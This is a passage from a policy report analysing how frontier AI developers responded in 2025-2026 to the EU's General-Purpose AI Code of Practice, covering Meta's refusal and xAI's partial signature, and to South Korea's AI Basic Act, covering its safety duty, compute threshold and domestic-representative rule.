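| Risk identification and analysis | Anthropic stresses weapons risks; OpenAI publishes the results of safety evaluations; Google runs early warning tests | Analysis of all four named risks, with estimates of probability and severity |
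| Acceptance criteria | OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels; Google's Critical Capability Levels | Measurable levels with a safety margin, and no release while the risks are unacceptable |
| Mitigations | OpenAI requires safeguards at its "High" level; Anthropic has a security standard called ASL-3; Google lists tighter security and filters | Safeguards that withstand attack, and protection against at least the attackers the Code describes |
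| Model report | OpenAI's system cards; Anthropic's online Transparency Hub | A detailed report to the AI Office for each model, with regular updates |
| Outside evaluation | OpenAI names several testers; Google describes unnamed ones; Anthropic refers readers to its website | Independent evaluation unless an exception applies, and access for outside evaluators after release |
| Incident handling | None of the three statements on signing mentions deadlines | A first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm |

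The duties to the AI Office were the clearest addition. Companies could previously choose what to publish about their models and when, but signatories must give the Office a full account by a set deadline. The Code also made changes to the companies' own policies easier to follow. Anthropic mentions that it had recently clarified which attackers its ASL-3 standard covers. A signatory that updates its framework must now explain how and why, and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days.

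The Code probably changed outside evaluation more for Google, which had left it optional for the most severe risks, than for OpenAI. Still, OpenAI had been free to drop outside evaluation at will, and under the Code it would have to justify omitting it.

The Code's list of risks may also have required companies to do new work. Anthropic acknowledged that the industry was "still developing best practices" for assessing the systemic risks in the Code and that different risks need different methods. A company with well-developed tests for biological weapons might therefore have had much less developed methods for assessing large-scale manipulation.

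The Code had the least effect on decisions to release a model. All three companies already set their own thresholds or standards for when a model needed stronger safeguards, and they kept that power after signing. They now have to explain those decisions to the AI Office, which could make a poorly justified release harder to defend.

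## Meta's refusal and xAI's signature of one chapter, July 2025 onward

Meta and xAI are the only two of the nine main developers that didn't sign the whole Code, and both complained of overreach. Meta refused all of it on 18 July 2025, eight days after publication. xAI said on 31 July that it would sign the safety and security chapter, which demands the most from a frontier developer, but it criticised the rest.

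### Meta's statement and the call for delay

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced the refusal on LinkedIn. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he wrote. He claimed that the Code created "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". In the text reproduced in TheFly's *Meta Platforms won't sign EU's AI code, Kaplan says*, he doesn't identify any of the uncertainties or measures.

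Kaplan also predicted that the overreach would "throttle" frontier AI in Europe and stunt European companies hoping to build on it. He cited a letter in which 44 large European businesses, including Bosch, Siemens, SAP, Airbus and BNP, asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock" on implementation.

The letter supports Meta less than the post implies. Its signatories wanted more time before the rules took effect, whereas Meta was turning down a voluntary way of complying with them. Mistral was among the European AI companies that had asked for a two-year delay, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*, but it still signed the whole Code.

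The campaign for delay began before the Code was final. On 6 June 2025, Poland was due to propose a "stop-the-clock" mechanism to the other member states. Helzer and Torres (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, backed the idea because they considered the Act's language too broad and its obligations unclear. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reported that the Commission had ruled out a delay for the time being. The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August as planned.

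Meta had also objected before the text was final. Before the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Kaplan called the proposed requirements "unworkable", according to the technology news site DIGIT. Google's Kent Walker called the plan a "step in the wrong direction" at about the same time. The drafters then revised the text, and Google signed it with reservations. Kaplan didn't explain in his July post why the revisions satisfied Google but not Meta.

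### Whether the Code goes beyond the Act

Since Kaplan gave no examples, the only way to test his claim is to compare individual measures with the Act.

| Measure in the Code | Nearest duty in the Act | What the measure adds |
|---|---|---|
| First report of a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm | Article 55: report serious incidents without undue delay | A number of days |
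| Safeguards against outputs that infringe copyright by reproducing training content | Article 53: a policy to comply with EU copyright law, including rights holders' reservations | A commitment about outputs, which the copyright duty doesn't mention |
| Testing by independent evaluators, unless an exception applies | Article 55: state-of-the-art evaluation, including adversarial testing | A rule about who does the testing |
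| Estimates of when the company will have a model above the highest risk level it has reached | Article 55: assess and reduce systemic risks | Forecasts about models that don't exist yet |

The incident deadlines are the easiest to defend. The AI Office can't enforce "without undue delay" unless it decides how long is too long, and the Code sets out those limits in advance. Meta could reasonably argue that two days is too short, but not that incident deadlines fall outside the Act.

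Copyright is less clear-cut. The Act doesn't say what a copyright policy should contain, as IAPP's *The EU AI Act and copyrights compliance* points out, so any code on the subject has to add detail. Some of that detail stays close to existing law. NEMO, a network of museum organisations, says in its summary, *Final AI Code of Practice published by European Commission*, that signatories may not bypass paywalls or use pirated content when they collect training data. The law firm Clifford Chance treats this commitment as in line with Article 53 in *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025).

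The measure on outputs goes further, requiring "appropriate and proportionate" safeguards against the risk that a downstream AI system infringes copyright, as quoted by COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain. Another company may have built that system, so the model's developer accepts some responsibility for a product it doesn't control. The drafters had already narrowed the measure, and COMMUNIA notes that the final version no longer targets memorisation, the storing of training content in the model itself.

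Bruegel (2025), a Brussels think tank, called the third draft "unnecessarily restrictive on copyright" but thought it sensible that models should not directly reproduce protected works. Meta and xAI can say that the Code's measure against such reproduction exceeds the wording of Article 53, but it is harder to argue that the result is unreasonable.

Meta's case is stronger on outside testing and forecasts, which Article 55 doesn't mention. A company could run excellent tests with its own staff and claim to have done everything the article requires. The Commission could answer that testing without outsiders is no longer state of the art, but a court might reject that interpretation of the Act. Some measures do go beyond the Act's wording, but all four serve duties it already contains, so Kaplan's "far beyond" is an exaggeration, at least for these examples.

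The European Commission replies in its questions and answers that the Code helps providers show compliance "without exceeding its scope or imposing additional burdens". This is correct in that the Code doesn't bind companies that haven't signed it. But the Commission also suggests that non-signatories compare their own measures with the Code's. A company that does so has to justify each gap, which makes the Code a benchmark even for companies that reject it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya went further in *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025), suggesting that the Code's structure could inspire binding rules. If Meta expected that, it had a reason to oppose the text as well as to leave it unsigned, though Kaplan didn't say so.

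The drafters of the safety chapter issued a statement on the day of publication, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. It predates Meta's refusal, so it addresses Meta's criticism only indirectly. The drafters wrote that the work had involved "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", and that they had assumed only about five to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. They warned that the Act's compute threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years and urged the Commission to narrow its scope. They shared the worry about excessive burdens but attributed the problem to the threshold rather than the Code. Narrowing the scope would not help Meta much if its best models were among the most advanced.

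The chapter also leaves room for other methods, which should merit "consideration for wider adoption" if a provider can show that they achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. A company that thought its own methods superior could have signed and relied on this passage, but the AI Office would have had to agree.

Kaplan's other claim, about legal uncertainty, is partly right. Signing creates no presumption of compliance, and terms such as "appropriate" leave the AI Office a lot of discretion. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reports that lawyers at William Fry thought the final Code left key questions unanswered. But refusing doesn't remove the uncertainty, because a non-signatory has to work from the Act's broad wording without the procedures that the Commission has accepted. Uncertainty would favour refusal only if Meta feared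 being held to a promise whose meaning it couldn't predict.

### xAI's signature of one chapter

xAI announced its decision in a post on X, which Shah (2025), in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, reported for Reuters. The company wrote that it "supports AI safety" and would sign that chapter. It said the other parts of the Act and the Code contained requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and it called the copyright provisions an "over-reach". When Reuters asked whether it would sign the other two chapters, xAI did not respond. The Commission's first list, published the next day, recorded only the safety and security chapter.

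The Commission allows companies to sign only some chapters of the Code, according to MLex's *AI model providers told they can opt out*. The AI Office can still check xAI's safety work against the Code.

xAI's complaint was about the Act as well as the Code, and no decision about signing could exempt it from the Act. Leaving the copyright chapter unsigned spares it only the Code's particular version of the duty to have a copyright policy, such as the commitments on outputs and complaints. xAI didn't say which provisions it objected to, and it gave no separate reason for rejecting the transparency chapter.

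xAI accepted the chapter that requires the most work and declined the transparency chapter, which consists mostly of documentation, so a wish to avoid work doesn't explain its choice.

xAI may have signed the safety chapter because it was preparing a safety policy anyway. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compares companies' published policies with the Code, dates xAI's Risk Management Framework to 20 August 2025, three weeks after the announcement. But it also dates version 1.1 of Meta's Frontier AI Framework to 14 July, four days before Meta refused. Both companies had policies they could have adapted to the Code, so having one can't by itself explain why xAI signed the safety chapter and Meta didn't. Meta's framework also shows that a company can refuse the Code and still publish a policy on frontier risks.

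### What "alternative adequate means" involves

The European Commission states on its list of signatories that xAI must show compliance on transparency and copyright "via alternative adequate means". The phrase comes from the Act and applies to any provider that doesn't rely on an approved code or a harmonised standard. These means have no fixed form, so the provider chooses how to meet each duty, gives the AI Office its evidence and explains why the result is good enough.

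xAI can meet the transparency requirements by documenting its models in its own format instead of the Code's form, provided the contents satisfy Article 53. This is probably the simplest part, because a developer already has most of the facts and only has to organise them. The training-data summary does not affect the choice, since every provider must provide one and the Commission supplies a template for it.

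xAI has more to justify on copyright, where it has to show how it finds and respects the reservations of rights holders who don't want their work used for training. In a gap analysis, it would then go through the Code's measures and explain any it hasn't adopted. For example, a company that doesn't filter its model's outputs for protected text might argue that it removes duplicate passages from the training data, which makes word-for-word copying rare, and submit test results to support this. A non-signatory has to persuade the AI Office that its alternative works, whereas a signatory that installs suitable safeguards can cite the Code.

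Meta has to do this for all of its duties, including the safety duties for any systemic-risk model. Its Frontier AI Framework would be the natural starting point for the safety duties, but it describes what Meta intends to do, and the AI Office may also want evidence that Meta has done it. No public record shows what either company has submitted or whether the AI Office found it adequate.

### What refusal costs and what it saves

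Meta gained no legal exemption by refusing to sign. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the Commission's powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers. These powers apply to providers whether or not they signed the code.

The main burden is likely to be the extra explanation that the AI Office may demand. The European Commission expects this to include details of changes to a model throughout its life. A developer that updates its models every few weeks could therefore face repeated questions rather than a single large filing.

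Companies that refused to sign also gave up some practical help. In the first year, the AI Office offered to work closely with signatories in particular so that their models could stay on the market without delays. Signatories have since formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently. Meta is not a signatory and has no place on the taskforce, so it has less influence over how the AI Office interprets the Code, which the office may use to judge Meta's own measures.

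By refusing to sign, Meta avoids the Code's specific promises, such as free access for outside evaluators and forecasts of its models' future capabilities. It can also change its methods without first checking them against a public commitment. This freedom is useful to a company that considers a measure unlawful or unworkable, but its value is limited because signatories can withdraw at any time. Meta could have signed, tried the Code for a year and left before fines became possible, though this would have hurt its reputation somewhat.

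Outsiders can't yet tell how large the extra burden has been. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026 but didn't name the recipients. Its publicly known questions about safety incidents went to OpenAI and Anthropic, both full signatories (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), so signing evidently doesn't protect a company from questions after an incident.

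### Open weights and training data as possible motives

Neither company mentioned open-weight release in its statement, but it probably made the safety chapter less attractive to Meta. In July 2025, Meta differed from most of the American signatories by publishing the weights of its Llama models, which anyone could download and run. A developer that does this can't withdraw the model later and has little control over people who remove the safeguards. This makes it harder to keep promises to restrict a dangerous model, make safeguards withstand attack and track incidents.

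But publishing model weights can't be the whole explanation for Meta's refusal, because Mistral also publishes them and signed the full Code. The drafters made some allowance for open-source models in the copyright chapter. The Act's safety duties apply to open systemic-risk models whether or not the developer signs, so a developer that refuses the Code avoids its commitments but still faces most of the difficulty of meeting those duties.

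Meta's later conduct weakens the explanation further. It released the first of its Muse models, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without publishing the weights. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Meta still planned to publish the weights of version 1.2 but hadn't decided about version 1.3. When Meta released Muse Wonder, its most capable model, in October, it hadn't decided whether to publish those weights either. If open release had been the main obstacle to signing, a closed flagship model would have removed it, but Meta still didn't sign. Having refused so publicly, Meta may have other reasons not to reverse itself.

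Publishing Muse Wonder's weights probably wouldn't change Meta's duties under the Act, because the exemption for open models doesn't extend to systemic-risk models. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, wrote that the decision on the weights would determine those duties. Meta says Muse Wonder matches ChatGPT and Claude at coding and professional work, although it published no benchmarks. If that is true, the model very likely poses systemic risk in the Act's sense, and the full set of duties applies.

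Lawsuits over training data may also have influenced Meta's refusal, particularly of the copyright terms. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors sued Meta in California for training Llama on pirated copies of their books. The judge ruled for Meta on fair use in June 2025, about three weeks before the refusal, but stressed that the decision covered only those authors. Other claims remained possible, so a company might hesitate to sign a text that rules out pirated sources and gives rights holders a formal way to complain. This link is an inference, because Kaplan's post doesn't mention copyright.

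xAI did mention it, and later showed that it was willing to fight over disclosure. In December 2025 it sued California over a state law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The lawsuit fits xAI's hostility to the EU's copyright and transparency rules, but it came five months after the decision on the Code and can't prove what motivated it.

Fear of lawsuits also does not explain why Meta and xAI differed from the rest. Rights holders had sued OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic over training data too, and all four signed the copyright chapter. They may have judged that a recognised compliance policy would help them in Europe more than it could hurt them in court.

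### The US government's criticism

Bertuzzi reported that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The accusation was about pressure rather than the merits of particular measures. "Forcing" is too strong, since Meta refused without penalty and xAI signed only the chapter it wanted.

The US administration has since pressed Meta to join a voluntary US review scheme. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invited developers to offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days of review before giving them to trusted partners. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that by late June Meta was the only major US developer that hadn't agreed to such reviews. xAI had agreed in May to give early access for national-security evaluations.

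xAI accepted outside scrutiny of safety and Meta resisted it, much as they had in Europe. Meta's refusal of the Code is therefore less likely to have been only a protest against European regulation. But the American reviews have a narrower purpose and include none of the Code's copyright or documentation commitments, so Meta may have had different reasons for resisting them.

### Developers that said nothing

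The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu are missing from the Commission's list of September 2026, but none is known to have announced a refusal. Their grade is therefore "no record", whereas Meta's is "refused". The Act makes no such distinction between companies with models on the EU market.

Less is also known about the internal rules of the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of safety policies has columns for all three, but the five frameworks it names belong to Western companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Outsiders can check Meta's framework against the Code, but they have no comparable document for the three Chinese companies.

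DeepSeek and Alibaba have published the weights of many of their models, so the Act's open-source exemption may relieve them of some documentation duties for any of those models that pose no systemic risk.

Some Chinese firms received requests for information from the AI Office in August 2026, according to Arab48's news report *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), though the Commission didn't say which. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says one group of recipients consisted of more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed training-data summaries nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. This is potentially more serious than declining to sign the Code, because a company that declines can still cooperate fully in private. It isn't known whether DeepSeek, Alibaba or Baidu was in this group.

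### Positions at the end of 2026

Neither Meta nor xAI is known to have changed its position. Copies of the official list from April, August and September 2026 all omit Meta and give xAI the same entry for one chapter. The list is unlikely to be out of date on either company, because the European Commission kept editing it. Between the April and August versions, eight names disappeared and one was added, which reduced the number of full signatories from 28 to 21. Uuk's newsletter of 24 November reports no change by either company, although a single issue could easily miss a signature.

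SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, but the Commission continued to list the signature under xAI's name with the same wording, so the commitment seems to remain in place. SpaceX could withdraw it or sign the remaining chapters, but there is no sign that it has done either.

Meta accepted a different form of voluntary oversight in the UK. When it launched its Muse product there in November 2026, it committed to a monitoring and reporting scheme with the data protection regulator, according to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026). The scheme lets the regulator follow the technology, the user experience and feedback as the product develops. It covers one product and concerns personal data, so it is no substitute for the Code's safety chapter. Meta's commitment still suggests that it will agree to narrow voluntary supervision, even though it has rejected the Code's much broader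 commitments.

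## South Korea's duties take effect and few foreign developers register, January to December 2026

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026 and, unlike the EU Code, binds developers whether or not they sign up. By early August, Anthropic was the only foreign developer that had appointed a domestic representative and completed its notice to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The government said in January that no model in the world fell under the Act's safety duty, and no developer is known to have submitted safety results since.

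### The safety duty and its three conditions

The Korean safety duty falls on AI business operators, a term that takes in companies that develop AI and companies that build products on someone else's model. Kim Dong-won (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, lists what the operator of a covered system must do:

- find, assess and reduce risks while it develops and runs the system
- set up a system for monitoring safety incidents and responding to them
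- submit the results to the minister of science and ICT

The duties are meant to prevent serious harm to society if a highly advanced AI gets out of control, according to the newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun (경향신문). The steps match the EU Code's safety chapter in outline, but the chapter is much more detailed. The Korean ministry has also published guidelines on advanced AI safety, according to the International Trade Administration.

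The duty applies only to a system that meets all three conditions in the enforcement decree, the government regulation that supplies the details of the Act:

- its cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 FLOP
- it uses the most advanced AI technology
- it could have broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or basic rights

Unlike in the EU, exceeding the compute threshold in South Korea doesn't create a presumption. The system must also meet two non-numerical conditions, which gives the ministry and the developer wide discretion to conclude that the duty doesn't apply.

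### The claim that no model qualified

On the eve of the Act's start, the government said that no model in the world met the standard, Kyunghyang Shinmun reported. A few days later, Vice-Minister Ryu Je-myung wrote on social media that even the leading global companies had not yet built a superintelligent AI with about 10^26 FLOP of training compute. He said one could appear at any time and that the duty was meant to prepare for this (ZDNet Korea, 2026).

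Outside estimates, however, put two xAI models above the Korean compute threshold. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates that training took about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 3, released in February 2025, and about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, released that July. These are estimates, not figures that xAI has filed with a regulator, and they could be some way off. But if the models are in fact below the threshold, Epoch must have overestimated Grok 3's compute by a factor of more than four and Grok 4's by a factor of five.

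Grok 4 is a useful test case for the three conditions. It meets the compute condition unless Epoch's estimate is badly wrong or the ministry's counting method excludes most of the training. It very probably met the technology condition when xAI released it as its flagship. It may no longer do so now that xAI has newer models, but the same test would then apply to those models.

The third condition is a matter of judgement. Kyunghyang Shinmun mentions that Grok had recently caused controversy by generating deepfakes of children, which clearly bears on basic rights. The government answered that existing laws on online content and sexual violence deal with people who make and spread such images, but the condition concerns the risk from the system itself. xAI has signed the safety chapter of the EU Code, which matters only for systemic-risk models, so the company would find it awkward to argue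 that its best models couldn't cause serious harm on a large scale. The ministry could reasonably find that Grok 4 met all three conditions, though it could also decide that the risk was not broad or serious enough.

The January statement is therefore defensible only if the government meant that no model met all the conditions together. ZDNet Korea's *세계 첫 AI기본법 시행한 한국…외신 평가는?* (2026), a summary of foreign press coverage, is consistent with that reading. It cites the *Straits Times* for the government's position that no model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria. Ryu's version is harder to defend because he named the compute figure. He may have meant that no model of that size was superintelligent yet, but the decree doesn't require superintelligence.

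The government's later actions also make the claim look out of date. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, told parliament on 23 October that planning for a Korean frontier model had begun in April because of Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models, according to Lee Kyung-tae (2026), in *종일 프런티어AI 공방…배경훈 "국가적인 전략자산 차원, 반드시 확보"*. He admitted that Korea had no access to Mythos. The ministry can hardly deny that Mythos uses the most advanced technology when it changed its industrial policy because of the model. This does not show whether Mythos also meets the compute and risk conditions.

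The ministry is not known to have named any system covered by the duty. Kim's article of 14 November describes the duty and its conditions but does not identify a system that meets them. A developer may have submitted results in confidence, but it would have had little reason to while the ministry's last known position was that no developer had to.

### When a foreign company needs a representative

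The duty to appoint a domestic representative doesn't depend on how powerful a company's models are. It applies to foreign operators that have no address or office in Korea and meet any one of four triggers. The lawyer Lee Su-kyung (2026), in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*, takes them from Article 29 of the decree:

- total sales of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year, or about $662 million at the International Trade Administration's rate
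- sales of AI services of at least 10 billion won in the previous year, or about $6.6 million
- an average of at least one million users a day in Korea over the last three months of the previous year
- an earlier fine for disobeying the ministry's order to suspend or correct something

Most of the nine main developers are far above the first trigger. Anthropic, one of the younger developers, had sales of about 13.6 trillion won in 2025, according to Dong-Ilbo's *앤스로픽, 오픈AI 이어 서울 교두보… 글로벌 AI 격전지로 떠올라* (2026). Mistral and Cohere are much smaller but probably pass the second trigger, which is low and, as Lee describes it, isn't limited to sales in Korea.

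The user threshold is meant for services with many Korean users but modest revenue, so it makes little difference to the biggest developers. ChatGPT had 17.1 million monthly users in Korea in August 2026 and Claude had 1.5 million, according to Segye Ilbo's *대화 상대 넘어 ‘일하는 AI’로… 기업용 챗GPT 이용 28배 폭증*. The decree counts daily users, so Claude may well fall short of the required million, but Anthropic's revenue brings the company under the rule anyway.

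A representative has three tasks. It submits the safety results, and it asks the ministry to confirm whether a system, such as one used in hiring or lending, counts as high-impact. It also supports the safety measures that the Act requires for high-impact systems, which includes checking that the documents are accurate and up to date. If the representative breaks the law while doing these tasks, the Act treats the breach as the company's own.

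So far, the safety results have had no practical effect, and the high-impact tasks have had little. By September, the ministry had received only about ten requests to confirm high-impact status, according to Seoul Shinmun's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과… “한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다”* (2026). It was revising its guidelines on these systems and aimed to finish in January 2027, or by the middle of that year at the latest.

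Appointing a representative is easy. It can be a person or a firm with an address or office in Korea. It need not be Korean, but the ministry's help desk says it should be able to communicate well in Korean. The company sends the ministry an official letter with the representative's name, address, telephone number and email address, and publishes the same details online.

A company that fails to appoint a representative faces a fine of 20 million won, two-thirds of the Act's maximum. The decree sets the same amount for a first, second or third violation. Lee Su-kyung considers this strict because a first offence gets no discount. But it is lenient for a company with sales in the trillions of won, because the fine is negligible and does not rise for repeat offences.

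A missing notice would be a poor reason for the ministry to impose its heavier sanction, suspending a service, and a suspension would also hurt Korean companies. Dong-A Ilbo reports that Naver, the country's largest internet company, has introduced Anthropic's Claude Code across its entire engineering organisation. Segye Ilbo reports that Samsung Electronics provides ChatGPT to its staff worldwide.

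Foreign developers also faced little risk of the ordinary fine in 2026, because the ministry's grace period runs until at least 22 January 2027. The duties still apply during that period, so a company without a required representative has been in breach since January even though nobody has fined it. Some critics wanted to suspend the rules as well, but Choi Min-hee, who chairs the National Assembly's science and broadcasting committee, rejected that in April, as ZDNet Korea's *AI기본법 규제유예 안된다...가이드라인 없으면 기업 위험* (2026) reported. She wanted to try the law for a year before discussing any suspension.

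### Whether a Korean subsidiary is an exemption

As worded, Article 36 covers operators with no address or office in Korea, but several of the developers have offices there. Cohere opened a Korean office in July 2025, OpenAI announced its Korean branch in September 2025 and Anthropic opened its Seoul office in June 2026, according to Dong-A Ilbo. Google, Meta and Microsoft have Korean subsidiaries. On a literal reading, the rule might not apply to any of these companies. The International Trade Administration seems to read it that way, because it tells American exporters that the rule is particularly relevant to companies without a local entity.

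The ministry disagrees. One of its officials told Lee Na-yeon (2026, *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동*) that the requirement depends on who actually runs the service. If the foreign head office runs it, the official said, the company needs a representative even if it has a Korean subsidiary, because the system is meant to connect the head office with the government.

This makes sense as policy, because staff at a sales office in Seoul may know nothing about how the parent company tests its models in California, and a subsidiary is a separate legal person from the company that owes the duty. The text supports the ministry's position less well, since a company could argue that its subsidiary's address is an address in Korea for this purpose, and the official spoke of a "need" rather than an obligation. No court is known to have decided the point, and a developer contesting a fine would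 probably raise it first.

In May, Cho In-cheol of the governing Democratic Party and other legislators introduced a bill that would largely settle whether foreign companies with Korean subsidiaries need a representative. It would require foreign companies to choose their Korean subsidiary as representative before anyone else, which implies that companies with subsidiaries do need one. It would also require them to report a change of representative, name a responsible member of staff and keep a permanent line of contact open.

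Korea made a similar change to its privacy law in October 2025. Before it took effect, the privacy regulator found that 16 foreign companies with Korean subsidiaries, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had appointed law firms or other separate companies as their privacy representatives, and it advised them to appoint their subsidiaries instead. These four companies had already appointed representatives under a law with much the same structure, so neither ignorance of such rules nor difficulty finding a representative explains why they were slower under the AI Basic Act.

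### Only Anthropic had finished by August

On 7 August 2026, Lee Na-yeon reported for ZDNet Korea that Anthropic was the only company that had both designated a representative and notified the ministry. Google had submitted an application and was correcting it at the ministry's request. OpenAI and others had not completed their notices.

The article doesn't mention Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral or Cohere in connection with this duty, but if Anthropic was the only company to have finished, none of them had. They were not necessarily all in breach, because some may rely on a Korean office and some of the smaller ones may fall below the triggers.

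| Developer | Representative under the AI Basic Act, 7 August 2026 | Grade for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Appointed and notified | Accepted in full, provided that it owed no safety results |
| Google | Application submitted, corrections under way | Accepted in part |
| OpenAI | Notice not completed | No record |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Cohere | No completed notice | No record |
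| Chinese developers | No completed notice | No record |
| Korean developers | None needed | Not covered |

Anthropic's grade depends on the ministry's view that no system meets the three conditions. If the ministry decided that Mythos did, Anthropic would have to submit safety results as well, and its grade would fall to partial acceptance until it did so. Google gets the partial grade because its application is clear evidence that it accepts the duty, even though the ministry had not yet accepted the paperwork. OpenAI said it would follow the rule but had not done so by August.

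The companies' own reasons for the delay are not public. People in the industry told Lee Na-yeon that the large developers didn't see a formal representative as urgent because they had been discussing the Act with the ministry since before it took effect and had taken part in talks about improving it. They said some were also timing their notices in case Cho's bill changed the rules.

Both explanations are plausible. A company that already talks to the ministry every few weeks gains little from sending it a contact address, and it might have to appoint someone else if the bill passes. The ministry's rules were also unfinished. The National Information Society Agency, a public body, had only recently commissioned a study to define the criteria for appointing a representative, the scope of the work and the procedure, and to propose changes to the decree. The grace period must also have contributed,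 since companies faced no fines for waiting.

The ministry regarded the notice as the minimum needed for regulators and users to know whom to contact, and as a symbol that the new law was working. It planned to meet the main foreign developers before the end of the year to hear why they were late, explain the purpose of the system and press them to file. Neither the outcome of that meeting nor any further completed notice is publicly known, so the August position is the latest firm evidence. Google had the least left to do and could easily have finished since then.

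Anthropic's lead fits its public attitude to the Act. At the opening of its Seoul office on 17 June, Chris Ciauri, its head of international business, told Korean journalists that Korea's decision to pass the law suggested a view of AI similar to Anthropic's own, according to Dong-A Ilbo. The praise also served Anthropic's commercial interests, because the company was entering a market it called one of the fastest-growing in the world.

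Amazon also praised the law but had not completed a notice by August. In October, Frederico Costa, head of AI and data policy for Amazon Web Services in the region, called Korea an important lesson for other countries because it had devoted the first year to guidance rather than enforcement (Shim Jae-min, 2026, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*). He said this was the right order, so his approval, even if sincere, rested on the law not yet being enforced.

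Foreign platforms such as Google and OpenAI must also appoint a representative by 21 January 2027 under a separate e-commerce law, which the Fair Trade Commission oversees and which is unrelated to AI safety (The Korea Times, *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule*).

### Lobbying over the compute threshold

American technology companies made most of their public arguments before the Act took effect, through a trade association. CCIA (2025), whose European branch had criticised the EU Code, sent the ministry detailed comments on the draft decree of September 2025. Its main objection to the frontier rules was that training compute is a poor and increasingly outdated measure of risk, because developers keep finding ways to get advanced capabilities from less compute and a threshold misses these efficient models. CCIA gave the example of the Chinese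 model DeepSeek-V3, which it said performs about as well as models that Korea would treat as high-risk but falls below the compute threshold.

It therefore argued that the threshold would apply mainly to American companies and not to their Korean and Chinese competitors, and that this could conflict with Korea's commitments at the World Trade Organization and in its free trade agreement with the United States.

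CCIA is right that a compute threshold misses efficient models. The EU can at least designate a model that falls below its threshold. CCIA's trade argument is weaker. The same threshold applies to every company, and American developers exceed it because they train the largest models, which are the ones the duty is meant to cover. CCIA also conceded that the requirements are not strict and match practices the industry has adopted voluntarily, so they are a small trade barrier even if they apply only to American developers in practice.

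The complaint is also hard to reconcile with the ministry's January statement. CCIA was worried about the burden on American companies, so it evidently expected some of their systems to exceed the threshold. If the ministry was right that none did, nobody bore the burden in 2026 and there was no discrimination to complain about.

CCIA asked the ministry to drop the threshold and base the duty on what a system can do. It also made several smaller requests in case the ministry refused, and two of them match what happened.

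| CCIA's request in 2025 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Abandon the compute threshold | The threshold of 10^26 FLOP remains |
| Write all three conditions into the decree instead of leaving them in guidelines | The decree contains all three |
| Delay enforcement for at least six months and preferably a year | Grace period of at least a year |

Korean start-ups also wanted more time, and Ryu linked the grace period to the pace of change in AI, so CCIA should not get all the credit. Writing the three conditions into the decree probably mattered more than the delay. The decree made the technology and risk conditions law, so a developer whose system exceeds 10^26 FLOP can cite them when it argues that the duty doesn't apply.

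CCIA also objected to the draft because the duty applies to AI systems rather than the models underneath them, so a company that builds five products on one model might have to assess the same risks five times. It wanted the duty to apply to the base model, with an exemption for versions adapted through further training. That would be closer to the EU's approach, which regulates the model. CCIA also wanted the ministry to review the threshold regularly.

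The US International Trade Administration takes a calmer tone in its export guidance, describing the Act as a "flexible but increasingly concrete" regime and advising American companies to treat compliance as part of entering the market. It expects the rules on telling users about AI to create more immediate work for foreign companies than the frontier duty will.

### The complaint from Korean companies

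Korean companies also complained of unfair treatment, but they thought foreign rivals had the advantage. Just before the Act took effect, Kwak So-young (곽소영, 2026) reported in Seoul Shinmun fears that the government would apply the law strictly to domestic companies and struggle to apply it to those based abroad. The domestic representative was supposed to correct this, but some in the industry expected it to be only a contact point for the head office, with no real responsibility.

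Experience with an older law partly supports them. Korea's law on information networks already requires large foreign platforms to appoint representatives. Google, Apple and Meta have used outside firms that do little more than pass on messages, according to a ZDNet Korea report on a bill Cho introduced in January to reform that system. The regulator has inspected these representatives since 2022, but it has no legal basis for doing so and depends on the companies' cooperation.

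The Korean complaint and CCIA's can both be right, because they concern different duties. The safety duty for frontier systems would fall almost entirely on American developers if the ministry ever applied it. The duties on labelling AI-generated content and managing high-impact systems apply to everyone, but the ministry can enforce them far more easily against a company in Seoul than one in San Francisco. By August, most of the foreign companies had not even given the ministry a formal contact, which supports the Korean complaint.

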